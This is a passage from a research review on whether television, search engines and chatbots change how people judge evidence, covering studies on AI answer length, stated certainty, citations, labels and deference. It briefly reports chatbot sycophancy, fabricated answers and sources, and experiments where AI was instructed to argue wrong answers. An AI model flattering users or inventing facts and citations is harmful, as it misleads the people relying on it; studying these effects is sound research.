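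The researchers needed towns that differed in television reception but in little else. Mediaset had taken over most of its 1,710 transmitters from local stations, about ten years before Berlusconi went into politics. Hills blocked the signal in some towns and let it through in others nearby. For each town, the researchers calculated how strong the signal was and how strong it would have been without hills. They then compared towns in the same area that would have had equally good reception on flat ground, adjusting for features such as altitude, income and education. The remaining differences in signal strength were largely due to chance features of the landscape and were unrelated to how the towns had voted before.

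Berlusconi's party won 0.85 percentage points more of the vote in 1994 in towns where the 1985 signal was one standard deviation stronger. The difference lasted through five elections and was 1.02 points in 2008. It vanished in 2013, but those towns gave 0.52 points more to the Five Star Movement, a new party led by a former comedian.

These differences come from a head start of only about three years, because nearly everyone could watch by 1990. Durante and colleagues estimate that during the 1980s, towns reached early had Mediaset for an average of seven years and the others for four. If each year adds the same amount, a large assumption, the effect is 0.28 points per year, or about 1.5 points over the average Italian's five and a half years.

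The most relevant results come from surveys and tests of individuals. The table shows the effect of a signal one standard deviation stronger, by people's age in 1985. The test scores come from an international survey of adult skills that 4,598 Italians took in 2012.

| Age in 1985 | Numeracy score | Literacy score | Interested in politics | Watches news mainly on Mediaset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | −15.5 | −11.1 | −12.8 points | +3.6 points |
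| 10–24 | −2.5 | −0.5 | +1.0 points | +2.4 points |
| 25–44 | −2.4 | −1.7 | +1.8 points | +1.0 points |
| 45–54 | not tested | not tested | +2.1 points | −0.4 points |
| 55 or over | not tested | not tested | −2.2 points | +16.6 points |

Most of these numbers are too close to zero to mean much. The exceptions are all but the last figure in the first row, and the oldest group's preference for Mediaset's news. Adults who had been under ten in 1985 scored lower by about a quarter of a standard deviation in numeracy and a fifth of one in literacy. Even these estimates are imprecise, since the 95% range for numeracy runs from a loss of about 1 point to about 30, and the range for literacy just includes zero.

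The youngest and oldest groups both voted more for Berlusconi, by 7.8 and 9.8 points respectively, but apparently for different reasons. The older people had grown attached to the channels and kept watching when the channels began to show news, which favoured Berlusconi. News can persuade people in this way without changing their standards. A change in how people judged is more likely among those who had been children. Durante and colleagues suggest that this group had become more receptive to simple political messages. In a collection of televised appearances by 15 politicians, Berlusconi used a larger share of common words than his rivals.

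The Italian results do not yet show that television changed standards of evidence. Nobody asked the viewers to judge an argument. The researchers showed that Berlusconi spoke simply, but not that early viewers voted for him for that reason. Weaker literacy and numeracy would reduce people's ability to spot a bad argument, but could leave their standards unchanged. Angelucci and De Sio (2023), in *The Cultural (Even More Than Political) Legacy of Entertainment TV*, interpret the results as a legacy of the values and worldviews that the programmes carried.

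The results also fit Postman's theory poorly. He thought television's junk was harmless and worried about serious subjects presented as entertainment. The Italian children watched junk, and it seems to have harmed them. Durante and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that television took time away from reading and other stimulating activities. They also cite earlier research in which educational television seems to have helped children. The programs, and what children would otherwise have been doing, may therefore matter more than the medium.

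### Search engines, confidence and memory

With search engines, researchers could at last run experiments in which they decided who used the medium. Fisher, Goddu and Keil published nine of them in *Searching for Explanations* (2015). In the basic design, some participants looked up answers to questions such as how a zip works, while others considered the same questions without the internet. Everyone then rated how well they could explain things in unrelated fields, such as the weather, without outside help. Those who had searched rated themselves higher, although their searches had taught them nothing about the new topics.

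A change of standards should affect even topics that people had not looked up. But the change was in people's opinion of their own knowledge, which could affect their standards indirectly. A person who overrates her knowledge has less reason to suspend judgment or ask an expert, so her calibration gets worse even if she still knows what good evidence looks like.

*Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) replicated the inflated confidence in four experiments. People who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain higher than people who simply read the same explanations. In the last experiment, some participants did not search but saw a list of results with short previews before they read, and they became as confident as the searchers. Eliseev and Marsh conclude that glimpsing the text beforehand makes it feel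 familiar when people read it properly. If so, searching itself matters less than it first seemed, and a chatbot that shows no list of results might not have the same effect.

The research on memory has held up less well. *Google Effects on Memory* (Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, 2011) reported two main findings from four experiments. People who expected to be able to look information up later remembered less of it but were better at remembering where to find it. People who faced hard trivia questions began to think of computers. The evidence for the second finding came from a task in which participants had to say whether a word was in red or blue. After hard questions, they were slower with words like "Google", as if the meaning had distracted them.

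A large replication project led by Colin Camerer repeated the colour-naming experiment and found no significant effect, even after pooling two rounds of data from 234 people (p = 0.45). Sparrow objected that the replication differed from the original. It showed each word more than once, had people memorise a number once per block instead of before every word, and used computer terms that had been current in 2006.

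A team in Berlin then changed all three in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"* (2020). In their main analysis of 89 people, participants took 71 milliseconds longer to respond to computer words than to other words after easy questions, and 4 milliseconds less after hard ones. This pattern is the reverse of the prediction, though the difference could easily be chance. The data were about five times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

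The finding about looking things up later has held up better. Schooler and Storm (2021), in *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information*, found that people remembered less of what a computer had saved than of what it had deleted, but only if a practice round had shown that saving worked. The effect disappeared when the practice round showed that saving was unreliable. People seem to have decided fairly sensibly what was worth remembering.

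Searching for information online may reduce how much people learn from it. In *Information without knowledge* (2021), people who looked up answers on Google learned less than people who were given the same information to read, according to The Hechinger Report.

These memory experiments are relevant to judgment because people check new claims against what they already know, though none of the experiments measured standards of evidence. A student who knows that energy is conserved can reject a bad explanation of a bouncing ball, but she might not if she relied on Google for that fact. In *Google effects on memory*, a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies), Gong and Yang (2024) found that people who know more are less susceptible to these effects. People who know the least may therefore also retain the least new information to check claims against.

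### Schools, institutions and time

In each of these cases, testing a strong claim about a medium led to a narrower one. Among the Vai, the evidence supported better explanations of board games rather than a general change in reasoning. In the search experiments, an effect attributed to using the internet required only a list of results. The broad claims that remain, such as Goody's about writing and Eisenstein's about print, are mostly ones that nobody can test in the same way. They may still be true, but this pattern is a reason to be wary of similarly broad claims about AI.

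Schools and other institutions produced much of the effect that people had credited to the medium. The Vai reasoning scores rose with schooling, and readers of early printed books needed someone to tell them which ones to trust. If chatbots follow the same pattern, their effect on standards will depend heavily on what teachers, editors and employers accept as support for a claim. A school that marks students on whether they checked an AI answer might produce more careful readers than one that bans or ignores the tool.

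These changes took different amounts of time to appear. The supply of books changed within about fifty years of Gutenberg, but the institutions took much longer. In Italy, people who had been small children when the channels arrived had lower scores on tests taken 27 years later. Search engines raised people's confidence within a single session, but a short experiment cannot show whether the rise lasts or adds up over years.

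An early study of AI that finds no change in adults after a few months could therefore be right about those adults and still miss an effect on children. Even a good study can leave a wide range of effects possible. In the Italian figures, the estimated effect on numeracy for people who were between 10 and 24 in 1985 was close to zero, but the 95% range runs from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 7.

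### Where the comparison with chatbots fails

Socrates also complained that written words can't answer questions and only repeat the same thing. A chatbot does reply, so a user who challenges its answers can practise questioning arguments as careful judges do. But it can also produce a smooth reply to every doubt she raises, right or wrong, until she runs out of objections, whereas a book can't revise a weak argument when a reader doubts it.

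The Vai results suggest that the effects of chatbots will depend on how people use them. Someone who regularly has a chatbot attack her arguments may get better at defending them, while someone who asks for finished answers may mainly get better at requesting them. Because the gains among the Vai were so narrow, neither habit may have much effect on how people judge a newspaper article.

Chatbots also adapt to the user. The readers Eisenstein describes could correct a printed book because they all had roughly the same one. Thousands of people might notice an error in a textbook, but only one person may ever see an error in a private conversation with a chatbot. Chatbots also tend to agree with or flatter their users at the expense of accuracy, which researchers call sycophancy, so two people with opposite opinions may each find support for their own.

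*The ChatGPT ways of knowledge*, an opinion column in KMWorld, argues that links on the web reminded people that knowledge comes out of argument, and that chatbots hide this. The French and English Wikipedias, for example, disagree about who invented the aeroplane, and anyone can open both. The search experiments cast some doubt on the claim about links, because people who had a page of links in front of them became more confident, while the column's argument suggests they would become more cautious.

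Because chatbots adapt to each user, their effects are also harder to study. Durante and colleagues could assume that two towns with the same signal received the same programmes. Two people who each spend an hour a day with a chatbot may have had almost entirely different conversations, with one checking legal arguments and the other asking for recipes. Researchers who measure only hours of use will average over these differences and could miss large effects that run in opposite directions.

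The institutions that helped people adjust to earlier media may also be less independent of chatbots. The Vai learned their script outside school, so schools could teach reasoning without it. Students now use chatbots for their schoolwork, and teachers use them to prepare lessons. People have also had less time to adjust. Mediaset took about ten years to reach nearly all of Italy, whereas ChatGPT reached more than a billion weekly users within about four years of its launch.

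Finally, developers train chatbots on people's judgments of the chatbots' answers. Earlier media also followed their audiences, through sales and ratings. But ratings mostly show how many people watched, and producers then decide what to make next. If audiences in 1985 had stopped caring about evidence, a newspaper editor could still have demanded it from reporters. The reward model used to train a chatbot, however, learns its standard from the people who judge the answers.

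## Experiments on what makes an answer convincing

To find out what sways people who judge answers, researchers show them versions of an answer that differ in one feature, such as length, and compare their verdicts. This comes close to measuring a criterion weight. The results are easiest to interpret when the feature is unrelated to whether the answer is right, because anyone swayed by it is then making a mistake, at least within the experiment.

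### Length and stated certainty

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read a language model's answers to questions from multiple-choice exams and trivia quizzes and estimate the chance that each answer was correct. Participants saw only what the model wrote, while the researchers could also see the probability the model assigned to its own answer, which chatbots don't normally display. *Nature Machine Intelligence* later published the work (UC Irvine, 2025).

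In the first experiment, 122 people read explanations in the models' ordinary style and could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers paired each right answer with each wrong one and counted how often a person had given the right one the higher rating. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgment 1. People averaged about 0.59 to 0.60 with the three models, while the models' own probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78. The models therefore had useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but their explanations conveyed very little of it.

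People also trusted the answers too much, especially on the multiple-choice questions. Steyvers and colleagues grouped the ratings by confidence, measured the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and averaged the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of ratings in its group. With GPT-3.5 the average gap was about 29 percentage points, and people who thought they knew the topic well did no better than the rest.

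Some of that error may come from the choice of questions. The researchers picked them to cover the full range of model confidence, and the models got only 50–63% right. Anyone who expected a chatbot to do as well as it does on everyday questions would have overestimated its accuracy on these. But that overestimate can't explain why people were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones, because raising every rating by the same amount doesn't change their order.

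A second experiment varied stated certainty and length. In one question, a moving cart hits a stationary one and sticks to it, and the reader has to say what the two carts then have in common, which is their velocity. The model gave its answer in nine versions. Each began with a statement that the model was not sure, somewhat sure or sure, followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The versions without an explanation had 9 words.

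Each increase in an answer's stated certainty or length made people more confident in it. The extra length didn't help them judge the answer. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and the data were about four times as likely if there was no real difference as if there was one.

However, when the researchers asked for an unsure explanation, the model changed the wording and also added reasons for doubt, some of them bad. One long version of the cart answer suggested that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A reader who knew some physics could have lost confidence because of that mistake rather than the tone.

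Giving weight to a source's stated certainty is sensible if it reflects how sure the source is. In this experiment, the wording did not depend on the model's confidence. The researchers then kept only the ratings where the wording matched that confidence, so that "I am not sure" went with answers to which the model gave a low probability. In this subset, people's confidence followed the model's accuracy more closely, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

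Even so, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they seldom knew a better answer than the model's. Across these experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

Other research also finds that stated certainty matters. *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI, found that people were more confident in their decisions when the system's certainty was high, though only by 0.2 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Adding an explanation made no difference to their confidence. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites earlier work in which a first-person "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to rely on wrong suggestions.

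Steyvers and colleagues offer two hypotheses about why models' explanations sound surer than the models' probabilities warrant. The first is that RLHF causes it, because people tend to prefer longer, more detailed explanations. This is consistent with the finding that reward models gave higher scores to longer wrong answers. The second is that once a model has given an answer, the most probable next words support it. If the first is right, a model's explanations should sound surer after RLHF than before.

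### Citations and explanations as evidence

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, found that people trusted a commercial chatbot's answers more when they included citations, even random ones. The answers had no citations, one or five, and some of the citations were relevant while others were random. Citations seem a better reason to trust an answer than its length, because a reader can follow them.

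People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, perhaps because they saw how poor some of the sources were. But participants chose whether to check, so those who did may already have had doubts.

The effect of random citations suggests that people can sincerely value sources and still find an answer more convincing just because it includes a link. In the ibuprofen example, the link to a health service's page counted in favour of the correct answer. An irrelevant link would probably have earned the fluent, wrong answer some of the same credit.

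An explanation should be more useful than a link, because the reader can judge the reasoning on the spot. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested this in ChatGPT's early days. In the study, 80 crowdworkers each judged whether 20 claims were true. Half were, and other people had written them all to be hard to verify. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. Some participants saw only the claims. Others also saw either ten Wikipedia passages for each claim or a paragraph in which ChatGPT gave its verdict and reasons.

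| What people saw | Correct, all claims | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

On average, people did as well with ChatGPT's explanations as with the passages, and took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, they did worse than people who had no help. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. When asked for their reasons, they often wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially if it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic and so trusted ChatGPT.

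People who read ChatGPT's explanations accepted 87% of its right verdicts and 65% of its wrong ones. The second figure follows from their 35% accuracy on the claims ChatGPT got wrong, since each claim was either true or false. ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims, four points more than they were, so they would probably have scored higher by accepting every verdict. But they would then have caught none of its errors.

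Si and colleagues also showed people ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim side by side. People then relied on ChatGPT less when it was wrong, but their overall accuracy was no better than with the Wikipedia passages.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) also found that arguments on both sides helped. Participants first rated how familiar each problem was. People who knew the answer could check the AI without help. Those who thought they might solve the problem with more time seemed the most likely to accept a wrong answer that came with a short explanation. People who had no idea how to solve it did better with explanations than with the solution alone.

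This suggests that people are not always easiest to mislead where they know least. Perhaps someone with partial knowledge can follow a short explanation and so believes they have checked it.

### What an explanation adds to a verdict

In the 2023 experiment, ChatGPT gave its verdict and reasons together, so the results can't show how much the reasons added. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues separated the two in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026). They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 320 people. Half read facts about students, such as study time and absences, and decided whether each student had passed a course. The others decided whether adults earned more than a certain income.

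All participants saw a prediction by GPT-4o, and some also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each decision, participants rated their confidence and learned whether they had been right.

The explanations had no meaningful effect on accuracy and no substantial effect on calibration. But people followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave only a prediction. An exploratory breakdown suggests that much of this increase came from cases where the AI was wrong, which would explain why accuracy did not improve.

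Marusich and colleagues had expected more persuasive explanations to make people rely on the AI more and get more answers wrong, but neither happened. Reliance seemed to taper off with the most persuasive explanations, which contained exaggerated and manipulative language. This offers some support for Mercier's view that people notice when someone is trying to sell them something. It also suggests that people are most likely to accept a wrong prediction when the explanation is calm and ordinary.

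The calibration result is only partly reassuring. The researchers measured how strongly people's confidence rose with their accuracy, which might not show whether explanations made people slightly more confident about everything. Participants also learned immediately whether each decision was right, which rarely happens when people ask a chatbot for advice.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that explaining an AI's prediction generally raised participants' confidence but not their accuracy. Participants got 37.0% right when they first answered alone. They did better after seeing the prediction, and ended at 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence was almost unchanged after the prediction, at 3.61, but rose to 3.81 after the explanation. Participants who started out more confident were also less likely to adopt an AI recommendation that conflicted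 with their own answer, with each extra point of confidence associated with about 42% lower odds of switching.

Explanations can help when readers can check them against something in front of them. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people and AI systems answered questions together, and explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. With the random citations, by contrast, readers had to leave the answer to discover that the citations were useless.

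In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of energy forecasts on two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, in place of non-expert human readers. They report that, across 2,730 judgments, well-written explanations raised confidence but not accuracy, and that placebo text raised confidence too.

In the first of the five tasks, the judges' mean confidence was 3.81 with the data alone and 3.92 with an explanation added, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations seemed to make the judges worse at flagging unreliable forecasts based on abnormal data. These findings matter to developers who use AI judges in place of human raters, but they are not evidence about what convinces people.

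### Why readers prefer AI prose

Experiments that change one feature at a time can miss features that nobody thought to vary. Another approach is to let people choose between texts and ask them why. In *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM- and Human-authored COVID-19 Information Explanations*, Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2025) had three language models write their own articles about false claims from 2020 that professional fact-checkers had debunked. Ninety-nine readers each compared five pairs of articles, without knowing that AI had written one article in every pair.

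Readers found the AI article clearer in about 62% of the 495 comparisons. The shares for completeness and persuasiveness were almost the same. Readers praised the AI articles' focus, accessible language and objective, unemotional tone. They also mentioned what the researchers call a "professional vibe", which came partly from references to reputable organisations. They found some of the human articles rambling, opinionated or angry.

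An automated analysis of the articles was less favourable to the AI ones. They contained less evidence and expressed less certainty, and standard readability formulas rated them as harder to read. The readers may have been right about readability, because the formulas rely on the length of words and sentences and ignore how well a text is organised. There is more reason to worry about evidence. Zhou and colleagues note that models tend to cite reputable sources even when the citations are wrong or the sources don't exist, and that this made the articles seem more professional.

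The researchers did not check the facts in the AI articles, so readers may have preferred articles that were just as accurate as the human ones. The human articles may also have been unusual, because the researchers used ones of 250 to 400 words to get pairs of similar length, while the average in their collection was 765. These shorter pieces may not have been the fact-checkers' best work.

Readers preferred articles that expressed less certainty, even though "I am not sure" made people less confident in the earlier experiment. Both results can hold because an article can avoid strong language without admitting doubt about its conclusion. Training models to sound more measured could therefore make them more convincing without making them more open about their likely mistakes.

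The three preferences in the COVID experiment were nearly identical, with 308, 307 and 306 votes for the AI articles. Readers may have formed one overall impression and used it to answer all three questions. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem. Three evaluators, all members of the research team, judged answers by four chatbots in three rounds. They often confused the qualities they were scoring, for example by marking an answer down for correctness because it lacked depth. They also disagreed about relevance on a question about train times, where one gave the lowest score, another a middling score and the third the highest.

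Long answers with many references tended to do well, even when the references were irrelevant. The researchers also asked trick questions. One was about a summit on AI and democracy in Brussels in April 2025, which never took place. Gemini described its outcomes and cited credible sources on related topics. When asked about changes to a UNESCO charter on AI education, Gemini correctly said that there was no such charter, but listed changes anyway. None of the evaluators reported this.

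Oliveira and colleagues had only three evaluators and no comparison group, so they can't show that length or references caused the high scores. Long answers differ from short ones in other ways, and some of the extra material may have been useful. Still, the evaluators missed errors even though they were academics who knew the experiment's purpose. Their confusion over criteria also suggests that developers can't learn how much raters care about accuracy just by adding an accuracy rating to the form.

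### The same arguments under five labels

People might also judge an argument differently because they think AI wrote it. In *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 Americans each read 32 comments on news stories and rated the logic of each comment from 1 to 5. Half the comments contained a fallacy. In one, the writer argued that fear of snakes had long saved lives in Nepal, so people should stick to the tradition. Each participant saw either one label on all 32 comments or no label. In reality, people had written all the comments with help from AI.

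| Label | Sound comments | Fallacious comments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 1.28 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 1.29 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 0.49 |
| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.42 |

Fallacies were most convincing when the label gave a human the main role. If people were less critical of AI, fallacies should have been most convincing under the AI label. There is no clear sign that people were stricter with AI either, since the small difference between the AI label and no label could be chance.

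Sound comments got about the same ratings under every label, so the human label did not make people more generous in general. A lower threshold should have raised those ratings too, and the five-point scale left room for that. People who saw a label that put a human first seem to have been worse at noticing fallacies, perhaps because they looked less closely. They finished in about 25 minutes on average, while the others took about 28. They were just as confident in their ratings as people who saw the AI labels.

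The group without a label is puzzling because its ratings resembled those under the AI label. Most people would presumably assume that a human wrote a news comment, so a label saying so should change little. Participants may already have suspected by January 2026, when the experiment took place, that unlabelled comments came from AI.

These results therefore don't support the worry that people judge AI more leniently. However, people trusted comments by a "human with AI assistance" almost as much as purely human ones, because they took the phrase to mean that AI had polished a person's ideas. If a colleague signs a report that a chatbot largely wrote, readers may be as lenient about its mistakes as they would be about a person's.

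It is unclear how far this applies to chatbots. These participants were grading strangers' comments after a short introduction to fallacies, whereas a person who asks a chatbot a question has chosen it as a source and wants its help. Nahar and colleagues point out that people sometimes prefer AI to humans when they need help with a decision. Boissin's work on conspiracy theories also showed that labels don't always matter.

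The researchers gave the same comments and labels to three AI judges. None of the judges' ratings changed significantly with the label, but the judges differed a great deal. The gap in ratings between sound and fallacious comments was 1.17 to 1.34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.65 to 0.80 for GPT-5.2 and 0.49 to 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gap was wider than any of these for people who saw no label, and narrower for people who saw the human label.

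People were relatively lenient towards hasty generalisations and false dilemmas, while the AI judges were relatively lenient towards appeals to nature and tradition. A human and an AI judge working together might therefore catch fallacies that one of them would miss alone.

### Old biases and changed standards

Nearly all these experiments took place in a single session, so they show how much weight people now give to different features of an answer, but not whether those weights have changed. Some of the weights are clearly older than chatbots. Steyvers and colleagues cite 1984 research on persuasion and a more recent experiment in which people found longer peer reviews more persuasive even though the extra length added no information. People who favour long chatbot answers may be applying a habit they already had.

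A bias that predates conversational AI can still do harm in training, because a reward model learns to weigh the features of an answer as raters do, whatever their reasons. But such a bias isn't evidence that conversational AI has changed anyone's standards.

Comparing the 2023 experiment with the 2026 ones can't show a change in people's standards either, because the tasks, models and participants all differed. Oliveira and colleagues ran three rounds over several months and report that evaluators relied more on surface cues as tasks became denser. But the researchers changed the questions and rating forms each time, so the evaluators' standards may have stayed the same.

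A better test would show the same explanations to new participants every few years. Another team could do this with the data from Steyvers and colleagues, which are public and include the models' explanations. Because the explanations would stay the same, a growing effect of length on confidence would probably mean that people had started to give length more weight. Researchers would still have to find out whether AI was the reason.

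Nahar and colleagues asked participants how often they used AI tools, mainly to make sure that the five groups were comparable. These existing data could also provide a first clue by showing whether frequent users were worse at spotting fallacies than people who seldom used AI, although the two groups may differ in many other ways.

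## Experiments on when people stop checking AI answers

A person who can't tell whether an answer is right can suspend judgment. The woman with the headache, for example, could hold off on taking ibuprofen until she can ask a pharmacist. Most of the experiments on length, citations and labels required participants to give a rating or make a choice every time, so they provide little evidence about whether AI makes people less willing to suspend judgment. Newer experiments let people decline to answer, or measure how easily they give up their own answer.

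### Film questions chosen to defeat the AI

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report five experiments with a total of 3,132 people. All participants were asked the same six questions about details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could leave any of them blank or write "I don't know". Some could also consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, but never saw its name. The researchers picked visual details that people seldom write about online because a model trained mainly on text would probably make up an answer, and Step 3.5 Flash nearly always did.

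In the first experiment, people without AI suspended judgment on 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could consult the AI. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers they had recorded earlier. This time the figures were 44% without AI and 3% with it.

The other three experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Paid participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for suspending judgment.

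| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Suspended judgment: no AI | Suspended judgment: AI | Correct: no AI | Correct: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence rating after each question | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Reminder of the payment with each question | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI answer shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
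| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Without payment, confidence averaged about 30 out of 100 for people who had no AI and 76 for people who did, though those with AI were right much less often.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. But the confidence ratings allow another explanation, that people felt more confident while their threshold stayed the same. Someone who answers only when she feels at least 50% sure will stay silent at 30% and answer at 76%. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare people who reported the same confidence and see whether those with AI still suspended judgment less often. The existing data might allow this, although it isn't obvious what a confidence rating means when the answer is "I don't know".

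The researchers also argue that people can't have been delegating sensibly, because the advice was usually wrong. This doesn't follow, since the participants couldn't have known that the researchers had chosen the questions to make the AI fail. When the researchers put the same questions to three leading models, all three failed on the hardest one but often got the others right. Someone used to those models would have had good reason to expect a useful answer. The experiments therefore show how people behave when their AI is unreliable and they don't know it. Nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right. In that case, giving an answer instead would often be the right choice.

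The fall in accuracy may also look worse than it was. One question asked what vehicle a character called Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, and the researchers accepted "a car" as correct, which a person guessing alone could easily write. Someone who copied the AI's more specific answer, a Fiat 500, was presumably marked wrong, because Monica drives a Toyota. The fall from 28% to 10% is only about one question per person, so one leniently marked question could explain much of it. The marking doesn't affect the figures for suspending judgment.

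### What payment restored

Under the payment rule, answering earns money on average only if a person is more than 50% likely to be right. Few participants without AI can have been that sure of most answers, yet even they suspended judgment on at most 41% of the questions. With reminders on every question, they lost an average of about 3 cents over the six questions. Participants with AI lost about 36 cents.

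Payment made people with AI more careful. They consulted it on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3 when they saw the reminders, and they got more answers right in all three experiments. In the two experiments with reminders, they also suspended judgment 6 percentage points more often. But they still suspended judgment much less often than people without AI and were less accurate.

Payment led people to suspend judgment more often, by similar amounts with and without AI, although Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to AI would weaken this effect. They conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgment rather than their ability. That seems right, because a few cents could not have given anyone new knowledge about films.

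The sums were small, and larger ones might have had more effect. But paying people more may not help if they overestimate the AI. A participant who believes the AI is right 80% of the time expects to gain 6 cents on every question by copying it. Raising the stakes to ten dollars would give her a stronger reason to find out whether she is mistaken, but she had no obvious way to do that in these experiments except by looking up the film.

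### Right and wrong advice on the same problems

An experiment in which the AI is always wrong can measure only the harm of following it. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) varied whether the AI's advice was right. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using seven problems that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

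In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some problems, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, with a short explanation each time. People who worked alone got 45.8% right. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one.

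Participants who could consult an AI did so on only a little over half of the problems. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Their average confidence in their answers was 77%, compared with 65% for people who worked alone. Participants who received more wrong advice were not significantly less confident.

Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, meaning that a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using their own intuition and reasoning. They distinguish it from offloading, in which someone hands over a task but stays in charge, as when an accountant uses a calculator. Cognitive surrender is close to what this report calls deference, but Shaw and Nave measured only the answers people gave. Someone who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing would look the same in the data as someone who copied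 the answer without reading the explanation.

Across all three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot and received a wrong answer followed it 73% of the time. Shaw and Nave count all of these cases as surrender, which is probably too many. The chatbot gave the wrong answer that people are already tempted to give, and people working alone answered incorrectly more than half the time. Some people may therefore have settled on 10 cents before the chatbot gave the same answer. Marcoccia and colleagues' film questions avoid this problem because few people would come up with what the AI made up on their own.

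The results also show why relying on a flawed chatbot can be reasonable. If the chatbot is right half the time, people with access to it solve about 51% of the problems on average, more than they do alone. On these figures, access helps as long as the chatbot is right on more than about 36% of the problems, assuming people would use it the same way whatever its accuracy. Most everyday chatbots are much more accurate than that.

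Shaw and Nave's second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds per problem. This bears on the disagreement between Mercier, who thinks distracted people change their minds less, and Kubsch, whose account suggests that they would accept more errors. People in a hurry followed about 72% of the wrong answers, compared with 75% for those with no time limit. They also followed fewer of the right answers, 67% instead of 80%, though the difference in size between the two drops could be due to chance. Hurrying therefore had no clear effect on how often people accepted errors. Some people ran out of time, which makes the comparison less reliable, and a time limit is not the same as distraction.

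In the third experiment, participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each problem whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice they received, compared with 20% in a group without payment or feedback, and they followed slightly more of the right advice. When the chatbot was wrong, they answered correctly 46% of the time, compared with 31% in the other group. Participants with payment and feedback were therefore more selective about which advice they followed, rather than simply using the chatbot less.

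### Whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser

That experiment combined payment with feedback, so we can't tell which of them mattered. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested feedback without payment. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. They got about half right, no better than guessing.

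They then discussed five of the questions with an AI, for up to five minutes each, and answered those questions again. The researchers told the AI to defend the right answer in all of the first four conversations for some participants, and the wrong answer in all four for others. In the fifth conversation, it argued against the participant's original answer. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

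The table shows how many people adopted the AI's answer to the last question. The top two rows come from separate experiments, in which the AI answered the last question correctly for about half the participants. In the bottom two rows, from a third experiment, everyone had confidently given the right answer before the AI tried to talk them out of it.

| Last question | Told the correct answers | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
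|---|---|---|---|
| One they felt unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| | No | 90% | 89% |
| One they had confidently got right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| | No | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, people relied much less on an AI that had been wrong. Without feedback, they did not reliably distinguish between an AI that had always been right and one that had always been wrong, since the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance.

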